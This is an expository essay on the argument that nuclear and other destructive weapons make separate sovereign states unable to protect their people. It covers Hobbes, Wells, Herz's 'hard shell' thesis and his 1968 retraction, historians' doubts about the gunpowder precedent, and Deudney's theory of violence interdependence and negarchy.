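# Violence Interdependence and the Argument That Destructive Technology Requires a World State

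## How destructive weapons became an argument for world government

According to one argument in political theory and international relations, weapons can become so destructive and far-reaching that separate sovereign states can no longer protect their people, so security requires a world government. The novelist H. G. Wells made an early version of this argument before the First World War. Scholars and governments began to take it seriously after August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs. The political scientists John Herz, Daniel Deudney and Alexander Wendt produced the main academic versions, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later extended the reasoning to dangerous technology in general, including AI. Much of the debate concerns what Deudney calls violence interdependence, the degree to which actors can do violent harm to one another.

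Most of the parts come from a much older argument about why people should have states at all.

### The state as protector

A state is usually defined, following the sociologist Max Weber, as a body that holds a monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence within a territory, so its police may use force but a private militia may not. This definition doesn't explain why anyone should want such a body. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic answer in *Leviathan* (1651), and his argument starts from the fact that even the weakest person can kill the strongest.

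Hobbes observes that people are roughly equal in the respect that matters most for safety, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of others. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house has to expect others to come and take it. The sensible precaution is to subdue the neighbours before they become a threat. Even people who would happily live within modest bounds have to do this, because some others enjoy conquest for its own sake and will grow stronger than anyone who only defends. Hobbes calls the result a war of every man against every man. By war he means a known readiness to fight, not constant fighting, much as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days. While this war lasts, nobody farms, trades or builds much, and everyone fears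 a violent death.

Hobbes holds that promises cannot end this war, because where no common power exists, any reasonable suspicion makes an agreement void. Whoever keeps his side first has no assurance that the other will follow, and so betrays himself to his enemy. People can escape the war only by handing their strength to one man or one assembly with enough power to punish whoever breaks the peace. In return they get protection, and they owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. This condition matters for the later argument for world government, because if some weapon left every state unable to protect its subjects, then on Hobbes's terms every state would lose its claim to obedience at once.

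### Why Hobbes did not ask for a world sovereign

States have no authority above them that can enforce rules on them as a sovereign can on its subjects. Writers on international relations call this condition anarchy. The word does not mean disorder, since states under anarchy trade, exchange ambassadors and sign treaties.

Hobbes wrote that kings live in "the state and posture of Gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. But he never told them to submit to a common power, as their subjects had. He explained in one sentence that rulers uphold the industry of their subjects by standing guard, so the independence of states does not lead to the misery of people without a government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* points out that he even thought leagues between states were lawful, and profitable while they lasted. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre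 extended Hobbes's argument for government to states in 1713, before any weapon existed that might justify doing so, when he proposed that the princes of Europe form a permanent federation and arm jointly against any member that broke the treaty.

Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, argues that Hobbes need not have been inconsistent in calling for a government over individuals but not over states, because states are much harder to destroy than people. Bull draws on Spinoza, who observed that a person has to sleep, falls ill and grows old, while a commonwealth can keep up a defence that does not depend on any one member. He also cites Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, for whom war was always a succession of blows with time between them to reconsider, and even defeat might be a temporary evil. States are also unequally vulnerable, since a great power or an island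 has less to fear than Belgium. Hobbes's argument for government depended on people being equally able to kill one another, which was not true of states. Bull adds that people form states partly to defend themselves against outsiders, and mankind as a whole has no outsiders to fear.

Nuclear weapons put each of these points in doubt. A nuclear attack can be the single blow that Clausewitz ruled out, a whole people may not survive it, and a small state with a few warheads can do terrible damage to a large one. The obvious inference is that what Hobbes showed for individuals now holds for states. The philosopher Gregory Kavka called this the "Nuclear World Government Argument" in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987).

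Bull raised the same possibility and was unconvinced. He thought states were still unequally vulnerable in 1981 and that the fear of death had kept the nuclear powers in their gladiators' posture without driving them to look for a way out. His observation about fear is a good one, but it describes what states had done, and he left open whether nuclear weapons ought to push them towards a contract of world government.

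### Wells and the march of invention

Hobbes did not explain why states would become more vulnerable over time, but Wells (1905) did in *A Modern Utopia*. Earlier writers had put their ideal societies on an island or in a mountain valley, and Wells objected that no such place could stay safe any longer: "The swift march of invention is all for the invader." A state might still guard a rocky coast or a narrow pass, but a flying machine could land anywhere. He reasoned that any state strong enough to hold out alone would be strong enough to rule the world, and so would be responsible for it. He concluded that a modern utopia had to be a world state.

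This argument is weak, since states survived the arrival of aircraft, and Wells was only setting ground rules for an imaginary society and expressly put aside questions of policy and method. Later writers still reasoned in the same way, arguing that when an invention removes the protection that distance and terrain used to give, political authority has to extend over a larger area. Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, credits Wells with understanding better than any other writer how technology makes the world interdependent. Deudney says that before Wells, people who studied the material setting of politics focused mostly on geography.

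Wells (1914) returned to the theme in *The World Set Free*, a novel about atomic war. In a preface added in 1921, he restated its thesis that the growth of scientific knowledge had made separate sovereign states impossible, and that keeping them might destroy the human race. He also admitted that nothing had come of this idea. In the novel, the world's rulers come to their senses after the disaster and rebuild the world together. The First World War had produced a feeble League of Nations, and Wells wondered whether the disaster had been too small, or too slow, to shock anyone into doing more.

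### Arming under anarchy

Governments without a protector above them arm themselves, and this can leave all of them worse off. When one state acts to protect itself, it makes others less secure and leads them to arm in turn, a problem scholars call the security dilemma. Suppose a government builds missiles only out of fear. Its neighbour sees the missiles but not the motive and builds its own, which confirms the first government's fear. This can happen even if the two had no quarrel to begin with. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains when states can escape the problem. Among other things, cooperation is more likely when a state loses little by being cheated and gains little by cheating. Nuclear disarmament looks close to the worst case by that test, since a state that gives up its bombs while a rival secretly keeps a few may be at the rival's mercy.

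During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union instead ended up with mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first. The ability to strike back matters because if one side could wipe out the other's weapons in a surprise attack, it might be tempted to try, and the other might be tempted to fire before it lost them. Once enough weapons on both sides are sure to survive, striking first is suicidal. Although neither side can block an attack, each can deter one by threatening to retaliate.

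Deterrence may not last indefinitely. In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), the international relations scholar Campbell Craig lists some ways it could fail, such as a warning system breaking down, a leader panicking, or a third party provoking a nuclear exchange. Even a small yearly risk adds up over time. If deterrence had, for illustration, a one per cent chance of failing each year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century.

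### World government and world state

World government is any authoritative political order covering the world. A world state is one form of it, a single body with a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence, which extends Weber's definition of the state to the whole world. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019), Craig takes a fuller list of requirements from Wendt: a monopoly of force, acceptance of that monopoly as legitimate by the nations under it, sovereignty (the ability to make law and enforce it on everyone), and the capacity to act as a single agent. Craig thinks the monopoly of force is the one indispensable requirement for solving the nuclear problem. The world state would have to take every nuclear weapon from existing states and stop anyone from building more.

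The European Union shows that a political body can have extensive authority without a monopoly of force. Its members have given up much of their sovereignty but still make their own decisions on defence, and the Union could not stop Britain from joining the Iraq war. Craig concludes that any world order built on this pattern would break down when a great power chose to fight. Deudney disagrees, arguing that a union of mutual restraints could control nuclear weapons without becoming a world state. Albert Einstein, by contrast, proposed in 1946 a world government with a constitution, courts to settle disputes between nations, and sole control of offensive weapons.

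### Five premises

Writers in this tradition seldom set the argument out in full. It needs at least these premises:

1. A weapon makes states of the present size unable to protect their people.
2. Protection requires authority as wide as the zone of mutual vulnerability, that is, the whole area within which people can do each other catastrophic harm.
3. Deterrence and ordinary treaties are not enough.
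4. An authority of the required width can be formed.
5. It would not be worse than the danger it removes.

The first includes Herz's thesis that nuclear weapons ended the state's ability to defend its territory. Whether this makes states "unable to protect" depends on what counts as protection. No state can block a large nuclear attack, but a state may still be able to prevent one by threatening to retaliate. Someone who counts that as protection will say that states with nuclear weapons can protect people as well as ever, or better.

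The second premise applies Hobbes's reasoning to a larger area. Craig and Deudney can both accept it because it determines only how large an area the authority must cover, not what kind of authority it must be.

Most critics disagree with the third step of the argument. Craig, who believes a world state is necessary, lists four ways people hope to avoid nuclear war while keeping the present system of states. Governments can manage deterrence carefully, with some arms control and a ban on new nuclear powers. People can come to find nuclear weapons abhorrent and absurd, as they came to find slavery. One state, in practice the United States, can try to become strong enough to win a nuclear war. Or, as the political scientist Kenneth Waltz proposed, more states can acquire the bomb, since fear of it keeps the peace. These approaches conflict (Waltz wanted the spread that official policy tries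 to stop), but someone who believes in any one of them can accept that nuclear weapons changed everything and still see no need for a world government.

Hobbes's own theory makes it harder to explain how anyone could form such an authority. If promises are worthless without a power to enforce them, then a promise to set up that power is worthless too. Bull regards this as a classic difficulty of the social contract and notes Kant's answer, which was that states with republican constitutions would one day be able to cooperate in ways that earlier states could not.

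Kant is also the source of the best-known worry about the fifth premise. A tyrannical world state would leave people nowhere to flee and no foreign power to help bring it down. Craig, following Deudney, replies that governments have usually needed enemies to justify conscription and repression, and that a world government would have no foreign ones. That seems only to weaken the worry, since rulers can find enemies at home. Rousseau objected instead that only a revolution could bring about Saint-Pierre's federation, and that establishing it might do more harm in a moment than it would prevent for ages.

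### Needed, likely, inevitable

It is easy to confuse the claims that a world authority is needed, that one is likely, and that one is inevitable. The first three premises support only the claim that people need an authority that extends as far as the danger does if they are to be secure. If such an authority is also possible and no worse than the danger, there is a reason to try to build one, but no reason to expect that anyone will.

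Suppose a hundred families live below a river that floods. A dam would take a thousand days of work and save each family fifty days' worth of losses. If every family worked ten days, each would come out forty days ahead. But no family will work a thousand days to save itself fifty, and each would rather leave the work to the others, since a finished dam also protects families that didn't help build it. So nobody starts, and a flood may destroy the village before the dam is built, even though everyone needs it.

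Political scientists call this a collective action problem. The standard remedy, as *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* explains, is an authority that organizes the work and divides the burden. The villagers have no such authority, and creating one poses much the same problem as building the dam. States risk more than the villagers, because a state that disarms alone may lose everything, while a family that digs alone loses only its time. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau ran into this problem around 1960. Both had concluded that nuclear weapons made a world state logically necessary, but neither could say how the United States and the Soviet Union would ever agree to one.

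To show that a world authority is likely, a writer has to identify actors with the motive and the means to create it. Showing that it is inevitable is much harder, because the writer has to show that every course of events, including wars and long stalemates, leads to a world authority, and that humanity survives long enough to form one. Wendt argues that it is inevitable, based on people's struggle for recognition as well as on weapons. Deudney argues that it is needed but not inevitable, because states may go on tolerating anarchy until a nuclear war comes.

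The existence of a world state also wouldn't show that one was needed. A conqueror could impose one even if nobody had ever built a nuclear weapon, and Bull remarks that Hobbes's theory gives people no good reason to resist a conqueror who is willing to protect them.

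## Herz: nuclear weapons and the end of the defensible state

Hobbes said that subjects owe obedience only as long as their sovereign can protect them. The political scientist John Herz (1908–2005) built a theory of history on much the same idea, and in 1957 he used it to argue that nuclear weapons had put the purpose of the modern state in doubt. Herz was a German Jew who studied under the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, moved to the United States in the late 1930s, and coined the term "security dilemma". He considered himself a realist, someone who takes the struggle for power as a basic fact of politics. His argument was unusual because realists tend to treat the state as permanent.

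### Protection and the hard shell

Herz's *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957) begins with the confusion in his own profession. A nuclear stalemate seemed to rule out major war, yet the arms race continued as if states expected to fight one. Nobody could say any longer what defending the national interest required. Even the function of the sovereign state, which he called "the basic protective unit", had become doubtful. Herz argued that the state is one of several devices people have used to stay alive, and that a new weapon can make such a device useless.

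Kostagiannis (2014), in *Realist conceptualisations of power and the nation-state*, sets out the theory behind this. People feel safer in groups than alone, but the struggle for survival continues because groups fear one another and the largest have no higher authority to turn to. Over time, people give their loyalty to whichever unit can keep order inside and enemies out, and military technology largely determines which unit can do so.

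In medieval Europe, the castle or walled town was the basic unit of protection, since a lord behind thick walls could hold out against his own king. Herz argues that gunpowder ended this. Rulers who could afford cannon broke the walls of their own nobles, and the new money economy let them pay for soldiers instead of relying on vassals. They also lined their frontiers with fortresses under central command. Subduing the nobles and fortifying the frontier each made the other easier. For example, rebels lost hope of foreign help once the frontier was closed. By the end of the seventeenth century, the territorial state had replaced the castle as the basic unit of protection.

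Herz said that a defensible state had a "hard shell". An enemy who wanted to harm the people inside first had to break through the frontier and defeat the army. He called this property "impermeability", and he used "territoriality" to mean the organization of political life into units with defensible borders.

Herz found the idea in the philosopher Leibniz, who had tried to explain which of the many German princes counted as sovereign. For Leibniz, a ruler was sovereign if he could force his subjects to obey and nobody could force him except by war. In particular, no superior could keep a garrison in his territory. Stirk (2005) points out in *John H. Herz* that this made sovereignty depend on actual military control, and so on a state being large enough to defend.

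Herz thought that much of international law and custom grew out of this physical fact. The jurist Hugo Grotius, writing in the last phase of Europe's religious wars, held that a ruler could intervene to defend another ruler's oppressed subjects. Barely fifty years later, Samuel Pufendorf rejected this as a violation of the other ruler's jurisdiction. Herz's explanation was that states' defensive shells had hardened in between. European states also seldom wiped one another out, and Herz cited contemporaries' shock when the old republic of Venice was destroyed. As late as the 1920s, the League of Nations rejected Liechtenstein's application to join, which Herz took as a sign that the League still expected a state to be able to defend itself.

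### Over and through the shell

The state's defensive shell had weakened well before 1945. A blockade can starve an industrial country that depends on imported food and materials, even if no enemy soldier crosses its border. Propaganda can turn part of a population against its own government. Aircraft can fly over both the frontier and the army. Herz noted that people had long foreseen the threat from the air. Samuel Johnson worried in the eighteenth century that walls, mountains and seas would give no security against an army in the clouds. Benjamin Franklin watched a balloon go up in Paris in 1783 and hoped that the impossibility of guarding against invasion by air might convince rulers of the folly of war.

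According to Herz, none of these methods decided either world war on its own, but they reduced the number of states that could defend themselves. By the First World War small states were losing the ability to defend their territory, and by the end of the Second even some great powers were struggling to do so. For a while Herz thought collective security might help. Under such a system every member promises to act against any aggressor, so a weak state can rely on the strength of all the others. He was still defending the idea in 1942, and he blamed its failure in the 1930s on governments that had not understood that a distant war could threaten them.

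The first atomic bombs had not especially alarmed Herz, but by the late 1950s, after the arrival of the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile, he thought that nuclear weapons might make the state indefensible, as gunpowder had made the castle. An attacker could now destroy a country's people without first defeating its army. Stronger states had usually been safer, but now the United States and the Soviet Union, the two most powerful states in history, could each be destroyed within hours, and their power made them targets.

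Herz distrusted the reply that deterrence could still protect both sides. In a footnote to the 1957 essay, he supposed that both governments are rational and know that nuclear war would be suicide. The United States still can't be sure that Soviet leaders are rational, so it has to allow for the chance that they aren't. The Soviet leaders know that the Americans are making this allowance, and may fear that it will tempt the Americans to strike first. They adjust their plans, the Americans adjust theirs in response, and so on without end. Herz concluded that this made sane calculation impossible, and he doubted that game theory could solve the problem.

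I think this is a good reason for being nervous about deterrence, but it doesn't establish that deterrence will fail.

 Governments can stop trying to out-guess each other and simply leave the missiles where they are, and the superpowers mostly did.

### What Herz recommended in 1959

Herz expanded the essay into a book, *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959), which covered the division of the world into two armed blocs as well as the bomb. The superpowers kept bases and garrisons on their allies' territory, and Herz read this as an attempt to stretch the hard shell around a whole bloc. By Leibniz's test, an ally with a superpower's garrison was no longer fully sovereign. Stirk stresses that Herz thought the old idea of territoriality could, with some adjustment, have survived this change, but not weapons that bypassed the shell around a bloc of any size.

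Herz also argued that the security dilemma had become absolute. In earlier centuries a state could make itself fairly safe by adding a fortress or an ally. Now a superpower could be certain of its safety only by eliminating its rival, and the attempt would destroy both. Herz added that such a war could still happen even though it would be absurd.

Herz's advice came in two stages. The more urgent was what he called a holding operation, to keep the superpowers from fighting while people worked on something better. Each side would respect the actual dividing lines in places such as Germany, Korea and Indochina, even if they never agreed on the legal status of the governments behind them. Each would stay out of the other's sphere, tone down the ideological quarrel, and try to see how its own moves looked to a frightened opponent. Herz also wanted nuclear threats to be used only to deter nuclear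 attacks. *Beyond Deterrence* (van Munster and Sylvest, 2013) explains that he feared vaguer threats might provoke a war, and that he didn't trust any proposed scheme for limiting a nuclear war.

Herz's long-term goal was universalism, in which people would see humanity as a single group with a common interest in survival. States would then either dismantle their nuclear weapons or hand them to a supranational authority. International agencies would take on problems that no state could solve alone, such as population growth and scarce resources. None of this could work unless people gave up what he called exclusivist nationalism.

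### Did he call for a world state?

Herz belongs to nuclear one-worldism, the view that nuclear weapons make the system of separate sovereign states unable to provide security, so world political order must change fundamentally. Many people who held this view wanted a world state. Herz proposed something more modest, though later writers tend to group him with them.

If states had handed over their bombs, the authority receiving them would have had a monopoly of nuclear force, which is close to what Craig considers the one indispensable feature of a world state. But Herz expected states to survive as territorial units, and even to recover part of their ability to protect people once they no longer held the bombs. He thought they would only stop being the "ultimate units of control". If states had dismantled their bombs instead, no world body would have held a monopoly of any kind.

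He also declined to design institutions. Van Munster and Sylvest compare him with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who thought that authority rests on a monopoly of force and wanted a world government for the same reasons that had once justified national ones. Herz thought detailed plans for such a government were premature. He believed a lasting world order had to grow from below, out of a change in how people thought, and he expected this change to come more from ideas than from a mass movement.

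Even after a general change of attitude, a disarming government wouldn't know what weapons its rivals had hidden. Herz had spent years explaining why states can't rely on one another's good intentions, so it's odd that his own solution depended on them so heavily. He later insisted that he was appealing to enlightened self-interest, not unselfish morality. But people who share an interest may still fail to act on it, as with the hundred families below the flooding river who all had an interest in the dam.

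Van Munster and Sylvest admit that the positive vision was thin on institutions, but they think Herz and like-minded writers can offer guidance, and some warnings, to people seeking new forms of global politics today. They place him with Russell, the critic Lewis Mumford and the philosopher Günther Anders in a group they call the nuclear realists, who believed that liberal society could survive the hydrogen bomb only by rethinking its foundations. The group attacked the strategists of the 1950s, who treated nuclear war as a problem for rational management. Van Munster and Sylvest see this attack as the starting point for a wider account of how people could survive and stay free in a world that had become a single political space. Someone can think Herz was wrong about the state's decline and still share his doubts about a peace that depends on frightened officials reasoning well.

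### Did gunpowder make states larger?

Herz based his forecast on the precedent of gunpowder, which he argued had made the castle obsolete and produced the larger territorial state. Nuclear weapons should likewise make the territorial state obsolete and require something larger still. Deudney later generalized this into the claim that political units should grow as violence reaches further. Historians have argued for decades over whether gunpowder had the effects Herz described.

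The economist Richard Bean made a version of this argument in *War and the Birth of the Nation State* (1973). He argued that changes in warfare between about 1400 and 1600 raised the minimum size a state needed to defend itself. A minor lord could afford a castle but not a siege train and a standing force of infantry. Bean cited the growth in central governments' tax revenues during this period as evidence that larger states were gaining an advantage.

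But fortification soon recovered, as Geoffrey Parker describes in *The Military Revolution* (1988). French cannon shocked Italy in 1494, and within a few decades Italian engineers had developed a low, thick wall with angled bastions that absorbed cannon fire and left attackers no safe approach. Sieges became slow again. Surrounding one of the new fortresses took many men, as did garrisoning a chain of them. Parker estimates that the armed forces of the major European states grew roughly tenfold between 1530 and 1710.

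If Parker is right, gunpowder helped attackers for a generation or two and then defenders, but its lasting effect was on the cost of war. The republic of Siena spent so much on new fortifications that it had little left for an army, and it surrendered in 1555. The Dutch, with a small territory, rich towns and good credit, used the same kind of fortress to hold off Spain for decades. Money seems to explain these outcomes better than size does.

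In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Charles Tilly compared rulers to racketeers who sell protection against dangers that they have partly created. A ruler who wanted to fight had to extract taxes and recruits, which required officials, courts and the suppression of armed rivals at home, and the state grew as a by-product. This is awkward for the first step in Herz's argument, because Herz wrote as if people attached themselves to whoever protected them best. In Tilly's account, many people had no say, and for some the main danger was their own ruler.

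People usually support the precedent with Tilly's count of around five hundred more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. But gunpowder explains the timing of this decline poorly. The Holy Roman Empire still contained some three hundred territories after the Thirty Years' War, and most of them lasted until Napoleon reorganized Germany in the early 1800s. By then Europeans had been using cannon for more than four hundred years. The remaining German and Italian states disappeared during unification in the 1860s and 1870s, when railways and nationalism mattered at least as much as artillery.

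Hendrik Spruyt, in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), asked why territorial states prevailed over the alternatives in late medieval Europe, which included city-states, such as Venice, and leagues of trading towns, such as the Hanse in northern Germany. These rivals could fight wars; the Hanse defeated the king of Denmark in 1370 and dictated terms to him. Spruyt attributes their decline mostly to institutional differences. A king could standardize law, coinage and weights across a territory and sign agreements that bound everyone in it, while a league had trouble stopping its members from cheating. Sovereign states also preferred to deal with others like themselves.

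More recent work weakens the precedent further. Scott Abramson measured the size of European states from 1100 to 1790 for *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017) and found that small states remained viable throughout. Where towns grew rich, political authority tended to stay fragmented, because a wealthy town could afford its independence. In *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2015), Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth argue that war did play a role, but their model attributes its effect to the rising cost of fighting. Governments that already had some control over their territory responded by building stronger tax systems, and badly divided ones fell behind.

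Some historians reverse cause and effect. Jeremy Black argued in *A Military Revolution?* (1991) that stronger governments made the larger armies possible. J. C. Sharman finds in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that the small European forces that sailed to Asia and Africa before 1800 seldom had the military superiority the theory implies. China also counts against the theory, because it was a vast, unified empire more than a thousand years before anyone there made gunpowder.

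The evidence supports a narrow claim about parts of early modern Europe, where expensive warfare favoured governments that could tax and borrow, and some of these governments used their advantage to absorb their neighbours. It does not support a general rule that more destructive weapons lead to larger states. Kostagiannis reaches a similar verdict by a different argument, counting Herz's heavy reliance on military technology among the main weaknesses of his approach.

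Even if the precedent were sound, it would apply poorly to nuclear weapons. Gunpowder armies were expensive, which hurt small states, while a country as poor as North Korea has built a bomb that deters much richer ones. Early modern rulers enlarged their states by conquest, but trying to conquer a nuclear-armed state is extremely dangerous. Kings also already had the guns, money and motive to take over when gunpowder made castles indefensible, whereas no world ruler existed in 1945 to take over the states.

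A world authority would also protect people differently than a king did. When a king absorbed a castle, the people around it gained the protection of a stronger frontier. A world authority would have no frontier to defend, because nobody would be outside it. It could keep people safe only by controlling the weapons within its territory, which is police work. Herz partly recognized this when he proposed taking nuclear weapons away from states but leaving the states in place.

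### The retraction of 1968

Eleven years after the original essay, Herz (1968) retracted much of it in *The Territorial State Revisited*. He now thought he had been somewhat rash. Trends he had expected to weaken the state had stalled or reversed, and he described a "new territoriality" in which the state might settle down again as the main political unit.

His most important reason was that force had become "unavailable." The superpowers cared more about keeping their existing spheres than enlarging them. They held back their nuclear weapons as a last resort, and were wary of using conventional forces too, since a small war might grow into a nuclear one. Kostagiannis finds it ironic that much of the holding operation Herz had recommended in 1959 had come about, and had worked so well that governments saw little reason to consider universalism once the danger of nuclear war seemed to recede.

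Decolonization had also surprised him. As the European empires broke up, their former colonies wanted to become sovereign territorial states. Herz attributed much of this to nationalism. In 1959 he had treated it as an obstacle that people would have to outgrow, but by 1968 he saw that it was holding states together and was much more useful for defence than for conquest. Israel and Vietnam showed how hard a determined nation could fight against a stronger opponent.

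An invader therefore had to expect years of resistance from the population, and had less to gain from conquest. Modern economies depended less on owning the land that raw materials came from, so a government could make its people richer through development at home. Stirk mentions Herz's point that even intercontinental missiles helped the territorial state a little, because they reduced the need for bases in other countries, which had been one of the clearest signs that the shell was gone.

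Herz still held that states were open to nuclear attack, and he added that modern technology gave outsiders new ways to interfere in a country without invading it. Under the new territoriality, a state was hard to occupy, but anyone with missiles could destroy it. He had once expected this combination to be a passing stage.

Herz no longer predicted the state's decline, but he was not confident in its future either. He thought many of the new states were artificial and barely viable, and that their legal equality bore no relation to their power. His essay ended by suggesting that it might be almost too late for the new territoriality to take hold. The alternative he feared was "genuine, raw chaos", and he did not suggest that a supranational authority would step in.

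Herz later complained that readers had misunderstood the word "demise" and said he had never predicted that the nation-state would disappear. This is partly fair, since the 1959 book left states in existence. But "demise" suggests that something will end, and he retracted more than he would have needed to if readers had only misread him.

### Which step failed

The technical step in Herz's 1957 argument has held up. Blockade, propaganda, aircraft and missiles did get past the frontier, and no government has found a way to stop a large nuclear attack.

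Herz's mistake was to conclude that a state that can be penetrated cannot protect its people. That was nearly true of castles, because a lord whose walls had fallen had no other way to protect anyone. But a nuclear-armed state that has lost its hard shell still has its deterrent. States without nuclear weapons have relied on other protections, including alliances, the difficulty of occupying a hostile population, and a growing agreement that borders should stay where they are. Holsti, in *The Paradoxes of Territoriality*, argues that the territorial basis of the state has never been more firmly institutionalized, even as governments lose control over what crosses their borders. Herz had assumed that legal respect for territory depended on hard shells, but it seems to have survived their loss.

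His claim that loyalty follows protection is harder to judge. People did not transfer their loyalty to a larger unit, but no larger unit was offering to protect them, and most probably didn't feel unprotected. The strength of nationalism suggests that he overstated the link. By 1968 he listed group identity and welfare alongside protection as things the nation-state provides, and a state that provides identity and welfare may keep its people's loyalty even when its protection is doubtful.

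How serious the mistake was depends on how long deterrence lasts. Deterrence could still fail, and Herz's worry about officials guessing at one another's guesses applies as much now as it did in 1957. His critics can say that states have gone on protecting their people, but states still lack the hard shell that Herz said they had lost.

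## Deudney: violence interdependence and a nuclear union without a world state

Herz argued that nuclear weapons had broken the state's hard shell, but he never said how exposed states could become before a world of separate states stopped being safe. Deudney addressed that question in *Bounding Power* (2007). He thinks people can live with anarchy as long as states can do each other only limited or slow harm. Once states can destroy one another quickly, they need a government over them. Nuclear weapons have put the whole world in this position, but he thinks a world state would be the wrong kind of government.

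### Four degrees of exposure

The book is a history of what Deudney calls republican security theory, the ideas of people in self-governing communities about how to stay safe from invaders and from their own rulers. These thinkers agreed that people are insecure wherever nothing restrains violence. Inoguchi (2008) explains in a review of the book that these restraints can be material or political. An ocean keeps two peoples from killing each other even if they have no treaty. If one of them learns to build ships, both lose that restraint and have to replace it with a political one.

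Violence interdependence rises as material restraints disappear. In an interview with Theory Talks (*Theory Talk #60*), Deudney gives it four degrees: absent, weak, strong and intense. It was absent between the Incas and Ming China, which didn't know of each other. It is weak between a coast and the overseas raiders who occasionally attack it. It was strong among the kingdoms of eighteenth-century Europe, which could take provinces from one another but rarely destroyed one another. It is intense among people who live in the same town, because any of them could kill any other at short notice.

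Deudney holds that people can tolerate anarchy at every degree of violence interdependence except the most intense. He calls anarchy at that degree a "first anarchy", which corresponds to Hobbes's war among individuals. He calls the milder kind, in which Hobbes was content to leave kings, a "second anarchy". Life in a second anarchy may be nasty, but people can survive it without a common government.

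The difference is whether a state can recover from a mistake. A king who misjudged his neighbour in 1750 might lose a battle and a province, but he then had the winter to raise another army and look for allies. If the neighbour grew too strong, other kings would join forces against the neighbour. These responses take time, and they work only if the victim survives the first attack. When violence interdependence is intense, a single misjudgement can destroy a state, even if states quarrel no more often than before.

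Deudney thinks modern scholars largely lost sight of how much states depend on one another for survival because they divided up the subject. Realists of Kenneth Waltz's school study violence under anarchy but treat anarchy as much the same everywhere. Liberals study how states depend on one another, but mostly through trade.

### From the city to the planet

In *Geopolitics as Theory* (2000), Deudney calls this way of explaining politics historical security materialism. He modelled it on Marx's view that a society's means of production determine which economic arrangements work, but replaced the means of production with the means of destruction. Geography and weapons together determine how much harm people can do and at what distance, so an arrangement that protects people in one setting may fail in another.

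On this view, people have lived inside rings of danger. Violence interdependence is intense in the innermost ring and fades further out, and technology has pushed each ring outwards. In simplified form, the sequence runs like this:

| Setting | Where violence is intense | Where it is strong | Where it is weak or absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ancient Greece | Inside one city | Between neighbouring cities | Beyond the Mediterranean and the Near East |
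| Early modern Europe | Inside a region the size of France | Between European states | Between most continents |
| Industrial era | Across a continent such as Europe | Between continents | In a few remote places |
| Nuclear era | Across the planet | Nowhere | Nowhere |

The Greeks needed a government for each city but could manage without one shared with neighboring cities. Early modern rulers needed one for a whole region, although the doubts about gunpowder apply to Deudney's version of this step as much as to Herz's. Railways, steamships and aircraft then brought the parts of Europe close enough together that wars wrecked the continent twice in thirty years. Deudney dates the last step to the middle of the twentieth century, when states developed nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles and began using orbital space for military activity. A long-range missile can now reach almost anywhere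 in less than an hour.

Realists often compare states to billiard balls, hard objects that collide with one another. In the 2024 chapter *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney says the nuclear revolution turned the balls into eggs. Many people first thought of merging all the eggs into one enormous billiard ball, roughly equivalent to a world state. Deudney would instead put them in an egg carton, which holds them apart and in place without crushing any of them.

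### The closed roads to a world state

Deudney later condensed the chapter of *Bounding Power* on world nuclear government into three arguments. He first claims that violence interdependence has become intense worldwide. He expects a catastrophic war unless states leave anarchy for a world government with real authority.

He then argues that the usual ways of making a state no longer work. The most common was conquest. When several powers share a territory and one grows much stronger than the rest, it can conquer them, as the kingdom of Qin did when it defeated six rivals and unified China in 221 BC. The winner needs a large military advantage, and the losers must be unable to cause catastrophic destruction as they are defeated. Nuclear weapons, which make it necessary to leave anarchy, also remove both of these conditions. A weaker state with a few dozen warheads can't defeat a stronger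 one, but it can make conquest pointless.

States have also formed when smaller groups banded together against a common enemy. The world has no outside enemy, unless people someday settle other planets. It does face common dangers, such as climate change, but these are mostly unintended effects of what everyone does. Deudney doubts that such dangers can unite people as an approaching army can.

Deudney allows that conquest could become possible again. He thinks the large military advantages it requires are unlikely to return "on the terrestrial Earth", but a state that controlled the space around the Earth, and could shoot down whatever anyone else launched, would in practice rule the world. He opposes large-scale expansion into space partly for this reason. In the same 2016 interview, he saw growing signs that better computing and cheap underwater drones were making the sea transparent.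 Nuclear powers can count on striking back because their rivals can't find their submarines. Deudney doesn't draw the connection himself, but if one country could find and sink all its rivals' submarines and destroy the rest of their nuclear arsenals at the same time, those rivals would again be open to conquest.

With both options ruled out, Deudney's last argument is meant to avoid Morgenthau's conclusion that a world state is necessary but out of reach. He argues that a world government need not be a state, though people assume it must be because the governments they know are states. It could instead consist of restraints that its members place on one another, which would grow more binding over time while nuclear forces become smaller and slower.

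Craig points to another part of Deudney's case. States developed armies, secret services and strong executives largely to deal with outsiders. A world government could do without most of these institutions, and its founders could deny it the means of repression from the start. For Deudney, the lack of an outside enemy therefore makes a world state both hard to create and unnecessary.

### Neither anarchy nor hierarchy

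Deudney pictures political order as a triangle whose corners are anarchy, hierarchy (in which some command and others obey) and negarchy. In a negarchy, the members hold power over one another, mostly the power to stop things, and nobody holds general command. This makes it possible to reduce anarchy without adding hierarchy, which cannot happen if political order is a line between the two, as scholars often picture it.

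Deudney wants to avoid extreme hierarchy for the same reason he wants to avoid anarchy. *Bounding Power* treats the two extremes as "fundamentally alike because neither provides adequate restraints" on violence against human bodies. Governments have killed a great many of their own subjects, so someone who fears for their life has reason to fear an unrestrained ruler as well as an armed neighbour.

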